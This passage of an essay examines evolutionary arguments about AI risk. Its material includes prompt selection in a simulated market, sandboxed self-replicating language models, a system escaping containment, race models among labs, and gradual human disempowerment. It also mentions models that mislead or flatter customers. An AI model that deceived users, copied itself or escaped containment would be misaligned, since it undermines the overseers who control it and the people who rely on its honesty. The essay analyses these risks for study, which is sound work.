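Boudry also draws on the engineer Eric Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), which traces people's intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every intelligence they have known evolved biologically. In a passage Boudry quotes, Drexler writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score, and engineers reuse the methods that worked. A company can retire a model and keep using the method that produced it, whereas an animal that dies young leaves no offspring to carry its genes.

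This is a strong objection to the idea that AI development must produce a drive for self-preservation. But Boudry goes further, claiming that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. If customers prefer a model that misleads or flatters them, the company has a reason to keep using it and to train its successors the same way. Drexler's description also fits the development of models better than the use of agents. A business can run many agents built on one model, shut down those that lose money and copy the instructions of the rest.

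### A market that rewards short answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty AI agents answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace each one, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model write a variation of that survivor's prompt.

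One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other charged one unit for each token (a short piece of text) an agent produced, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. In a neutral control, the experimenters removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. They ran each condition ten times and never told the agents about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy.

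| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left at the end (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed even though the charge for tokens did not penalise it directly. The model works out long multiplications by writing down the steps, and across all the agents the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. Selection for short answers favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and agents that showed no working usually got the answer wrong. Accuracy was a correlated trait, which fell because selection reduced the number of tokens. Similarly, dog breeders who selected for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

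The Price equation shows why this happens. If each extra token lowers an agent's fitness by *b*, and accuracy has no effect of its own, then

cov(fitness, accuracy) = −*b* × cov(tokens, accuracy)

Since tokens and accuracy rise together, the right-hand side is negative and average accuracy falls. The neutral control helps separate this effect from changes caused by the model rewriting prompts. Accuracy also rose in the control, though not statistically significantly, so rewriting may favour more careful prompts even without selection. If so, selection for short answers lowered accuracy despite that tendency. Rewriting may also explain some of the improvement in the market with fines, but final accuracy there was still significantly higher than in the control.

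Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to Hendrycks's selfish ones. But the experiment is a breeder scenario, because people set the payments and controlled the copying. It shows that breeding can produce something the breeder would not want, even without competition among breeders. Boudry and Friederich never denied this, and the agents showed no sign of wanting to survive or dominate. But the result does undermine the stronger claim that AIs will serve people as long as people choose the selection criteria. That claim holds only if the criteria cover everything that matters, or if the traits left out do not get worse as the selected ones improve.

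A customer who checked the answers would soon stop paying for 10% accuracy, so the result applies best where people can't or don't check an AI's work. To support their worry about cognitive ability, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry need evidence that controllability falls as ability rises, but this experiment measured neither general ability nor controllability.

### Language models that train their own offspring

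The agents in the market could not reproduce by themselves. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, gave very small language models a way to do so. Each model learned to write one text, its genome. A sandbox ran the text as a program, which trained a new model to write the same text. Because language models choose their output partly at random, they sometimes miscopied the genome, and these errors served as mutations.

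In the first lineage, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring in each generation were exact copies. The rest had lethal mutations, because almost any error in the code stopped the program from working. Hintze then added comments, which don't affect how the program runs. One copying error in the comments survived, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

To test selection, Hintze started a population of 100 with a model that copied itself badly and gave it settings that could mutate without breaking the program. Every model had the same amount of compute for its own training and for producing offspring. In 16 generations, the average share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%. An earlier version of the experiment had favoured models that needed little compute to train, whether or not their offspring worked. In one generation, a mutant that barely trained took 99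 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze also let models copy their weights directly, using a line of code that made small random changes. In 12 of the 100 populations with the highest mutation rate, a mutation turned most of that line into a comment. The models then made perfect copies, which took over because none carried a lethal mutation, and evolution in those populations stopped. Hintze ran 80 further populations in which exact copies had a fitness of zero, and all of them died out.

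Large models are much harder to reproduce by training. Hintze trained a copy of Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, on two billion tokens of its parent's output. This took about two days on a specialised chip, and the copy recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks. A model's file is easy to copy exactly, but selection cannot act on exact copies because they do not vary. A system that escapes containment is therefore not yet a lineage that reproduces and varies. Identical copies could still do harm, but unlike with bacteria, removing some would not make the rest more resistant.

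Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether an AI system could become a lineage. They would look for the ability to create new copies, lasting traits that copies inherit, ways for those traits to change, pressures that favour some versions, and access to resources such as cloud computers. The inherited traits can be prompts, memories or tools as well as weights, which makes Hintze's result about perfect copying less reassuring. In the simulated market, every agent ran on identical weights, yet selection on their prompts alone was enough to ruin their accuracy.

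## Selection among labs and among states

Companies compete to build AI systems, and states compete to be home to the most successful companies. Selection at these two levels can favor opposite traits. A careful lab may lose ground to careless competitors in its own country, even if having mostly careful labs helps that country compete with others. Biologists use the term multilevel selection for selection that acts at once on individuals within groups and on the groups themselves.

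### How a trait can lose in every group and still spread

Suppose two blocs of countries have 100 AI labs each. In the first bloc 80% of the labs are careful, and in the second 20% are. Labs multiply when founders or investors set up new ones that copy them. If *p* is the share of a bloc's labs that are careful, the number of careful labs there grows by a factor of 1 + 2*p* each round, and the number of careless labs by a factor of 1.2 + 2*p*. Within a bloc, the factor for careless labs is always 0.2 higher, but both kinds multiply faster when more of the bloc's labs are careful, perhaps because customers trust a bloc that has few accidents.

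| | Careful labs at the start | Careful labs after one round |
|---|---|---|
| First bloc | 80 of 100 (80%) | 208 of 264 (78.8%) |
| Second bloc | 20 of 100 (20%) | 28 of 156 (17.9%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 236 of 420 (56.2%) |

The careful share falls in both blocs and rises overall, because the bloc with more careful labs grows faster. A two-level version of the Price equation separates the two effects:

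change in average trait = [cov(group fitness, group average) + mean(group fitness × change within group)] / average fitness

Here the trait is being careful, and a bloc's fitness is the factor by which it grows. This is 2.64 for the first bloc and 1.56 for the second, with an average of 2.1. Dividing the covariance, 0.162, by this average gives an increase of 7.7 percentage points. Dividing the second term, −0.032, by the same average gives a decrease of 1.5 points.

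If both blocs start with 50% careful labs, they grow equally fast, the covariance is zero, and the careful share falls to 47.6%. For careful labs to gain overall, one bloc must start at least 16 percentage points above 50% and the other at least 16 points below. Donohue (2003) states the general rule that living populations respond to group selection most easily when genetic variation is small within groups and large among them.

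All these figures are invented. They assume that labs never change policy or move to the other bloc, that a bloc's labs share the benefits of care equally, and that nothing limits growth. Even then, if the same rules apply every round, the careful share peaks at about 70% in the sixth round and then falls. By the sixth round, 97% of all labs are in the first bloc, so its faster growth can barely raise the careful share any further, while the careless labs inside it keep gaining.

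### Wade's flour beetles

The biologist Michael Wade showed in *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976) that selection among groups can outweigh selection within them. He started each population of flour beetles with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. In one set of lines he bred the next round from the populations with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In a control set he did not select among populations, and the average fell from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, because selection among individual beetles favoured traits that kept numbers down. After the same nine rounds, the lines selected for large populations averaged 178 adults and the lines selected for small ones averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014).

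The small populations became small in different ways. Goldsby and colleagues describe them as more cannibalistic, but Wade's measurements show this for only some of them. In others, the beetles took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade had selected these populations for a low head count, so any trait that lowered the count was favoured. A government that favoured labs with few reported accidents could likewise end up with safer labs, or with labs that report fewer of their accidents.

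ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes a review by Charles Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, who concluded that selection between groups had worked in every laboratory experiment that tested it, even when selection within groups opposed it. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* argues that group selection needs conditions too extreme to occur in nature, so Wade had to create them. Both claims can be true, because Wade chose which populations would reproduce every 37 days, whereas wild groups often outlast many generations of their members, which makes selection among them slow.

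Another drawback of group selection, even where it works, is that it favours kindness within groups and viciousness between them, as Hendrycks points out. Chimpanzees help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy. The two blocs could grow peacefully by winning customers, but a bloc might also do well by having its labs cooperate at home to defeat the rival abroad.

### Whether labs and states can evolve

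Labs and states are much less suited to natural selection than beetles are. Perhaps a dozen companies train the leading models, and most of them are in the United States or China. In a population that small, luck matters more than a moderate advantage. In a common population genetics model, one random member dies at each step and is replaced by a copy of another, with fitter members more likely to be copied. In this model, a new variant with a 5% advantage eventually takes over a population of ten about 12% of the time, compared with 10% for a variant with no advantage. In a population of a thousand, the same advantage raises the chance from 0.1% to almost 5%.

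States rarely cease to exist and hardly ever produce new states. Boudry and Friederich list empires and human societies among the marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Companies fail more often, and their employees leave to found new ones, but the new companies need not resemble the old. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with a declared focus on safety, so the new company differed from the old one in the trait at issue. A change of chief executive can also alter a lab's policy suddenly.

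Labs copy one another's products and methods too. This horizontal transmission makes blocs more alike, and the example above shows that the careful bloc's advantage disappears quickly once they are alike. Practices are better candidates for selection than companies, because a training method or a habit of releasing models after a few weeks of testing can spread to many teams in a year and stay recognisable. Selection may therefore help explain why a shortcut becomes standard across the industry, but it is little help in predicting which lab or state will prevail.

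### Racing on purpose

Labs can also cut safety without any selection, because their managers expect rivals to do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the original model of this. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

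If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs two effects of cutting safety slightly. For each unit of safety given up, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier. The two effects balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. If teams know one another's capabilities, the best team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

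The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ set to 2. Capability can therefore add at most 2 points to a team's score, while dropping all precautions adds 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
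| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to cut corners. AI labs publish their test scores, so they are closer to the case where teams know their rivals' progress than to the case where they don't. But the model describes a single race with one decisive winner, while real labs release new AI systems every few months and can learn from one another's accidents.

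The teams in this race don't reproduce, and they would behave the same way if they never met again. The difference matters for policy. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, since fewer competitors usually means less risk. But in the two-bloc example, a merger would put all 200 labs into one pool, and the careful share would fall to 47.6% instead of rising to 56.2%. Real AI labs are few, and the people who run them watch their rivals closely, so the race model is the better guide.

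People do seem to respond to rivals in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which paid more and moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

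The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Later exploratory analyses found that the opponent's last choice did predict them. In the fullest regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to be less safe, but this result is fragile. Being ahead made players significantly safer in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only when both players had just chosen safe development.

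Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which more profitable strategies spread. Strong selection in this model favours players who are always unsafe when the risk is low, and players who start safe and then respond to their opponent when the risk is highest. But the model fits the data best when selection is 200 times weaker and players often switch strategy at random. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that players react to rivals than that selection shapes their strategies. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a lab's mistakes can harm everyone.

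### Whether competition has made AI less safe

Hendrycks argues that competition to build the most impressive models has already led developers to give up transparency and control at each stage of AI development. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, and its separate parts had separate functions. In the 2010s, AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself. Large language models then developed skills that nobody had planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

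AI systems became less transparent when developers moved from hand-written rules to deep learning, but this history does not show that competition caused the move. A single company with no rivals would also have switched, because nobody knew how to write rules that would let a program hold a conversation. To show that competition was the cause, Hendrycks would need to compare labs under more and less competitive pressure, and he has no such comparison.

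The companies' own safety policies are more direct evidence. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 that it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would then press the US government to regulate.

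These clauses resemble the strategies of players who stay safe until their opponent doesn't. Under them, one careless developer could lead several others to loosen their safeguards. But the clauses only state what a company might do, and OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would slow the decline in safeguards if the company kept it.

Other industries show that competition and safety can rise together. Boudry and Friederich describe how flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, who care about crashes. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy became one of the safest sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards. Some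 analysts now think nuclear safety rules are too strict.

Regulators played a large part in both cases, and Boudry and Friederich admit that AI would be harder to regulate. A nuclear inspector can concentrate on known failures such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in many ways that nobody has listed. Airline passengers also choose the airline and suffer if it crashes, so an unsafe airline loses customers. Someone who asks an AI to help attack a hospital's computers may be satisfied with the product, because the victims are other people. Competition will probably reduce the harms that customers notice and dislike, and liability law can give companies a reason to reduce some of the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise holds that the effect of competition on safety has to be established in each setting, because liability, coordination and the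 benefits of reliable systems can all change it.

Labs have some room to be careful. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In the model's system card, the company said it spent those months on safety research and testing partly because of the danger of a race that lowers safety standards. But OpenAI seems to have had a clear lead at the time, and in the race model a team with a large lead can take more precautions, so we can't infer from the delay what the company would do with a rival close behind.

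Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and has not suffered commercially. In September 2025 it announced that its annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion at the start of the year to over $5 billion by August. This is evidence against the simple claim that careful labs must lose. It is weaker evidence that being careful helps a lab commercially, because customers may be buying the models for their ability to write software, and because a lab's reputation for safety is easier to observe than its actual safety.

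### People inside competing groups

A company or state can outcompete its rivals while the people inside it lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders. If AI can do all this work, institutions that rely on people will be at a disadvantage against those that don't. A government funded by taxes on automated industry has less reason to care whether its citizens approve of it. This can happen without any AI seeking power, and each step may look sensible to the people who take it.

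In this argument, managers and ministers choose to automate, and competition selects against those who refuse. The argument doesn't depend on selfish machines, so the objections to Hendrycks's account of motives don't refute it. It does depend on people failing to protect their position with their votes and property while these still give them power, which is possible but not certain. Norway has drawn large revenues from oil for decades and is still a democracy, which suggests that institutions can outlast the economic need for them if they are strong enough beforehand. A state that protected its people would also have to avoid falling far behind rivals that didn't, and nobody knows how much of a disadvantage that protection would be.

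In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) considers how a person and an AI could become a single unit of selection. Something similar happened when two free-living microbes merged to form the ancestor of all complex cells. Rainey proposes that everyone might carry an AI device, and that parents' devices would pass their algorithms to the children's devices. Pairs of person and device would then vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Selection among pairs would make each partner more dependent on the other.

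An experiment with bacteria shows how outside conditions can make a group reproduce before it can do so on its own. The experimenters put equal numbers of red and green cells of one species into each of 60 wells, so that each community looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept 30 communities and used two samples from each to start new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green cells took over within 35 rounds. Both colours survived when they chose the yellowest communities, because selection among communities outweighed selection among cells, as in Wade's beetles.

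Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three ways AI might affect human evolution. First, AI systems that do not reproduce might change the conditions under which human groups compete. Second, AI lineages that do reproduce might enter partnerships with people. Third, AI might become part of how children develop, passed down like language but tied to a family. Only the second and third could produce a new evolutionary individual, because in the first the combination of human and AI never reproduces as a whole.

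The inheritance of devices is the weak point. If there are 25 to 120 generations of AI for each human one, as Lo and Zhao estimate, a parent's model will be obsolete long before the child grows up. Companies also update millions of devices at once, which makes the pairs more alike and leaves little variation for selection to act on. Personal memories and settings might still pass from parent to child, or a government could require children's devices to copy their parents' devices. Rainey thinks a society could engineer the transition by controlling people's behaviour in this way, and warns that someone might do so with malevolent aims.
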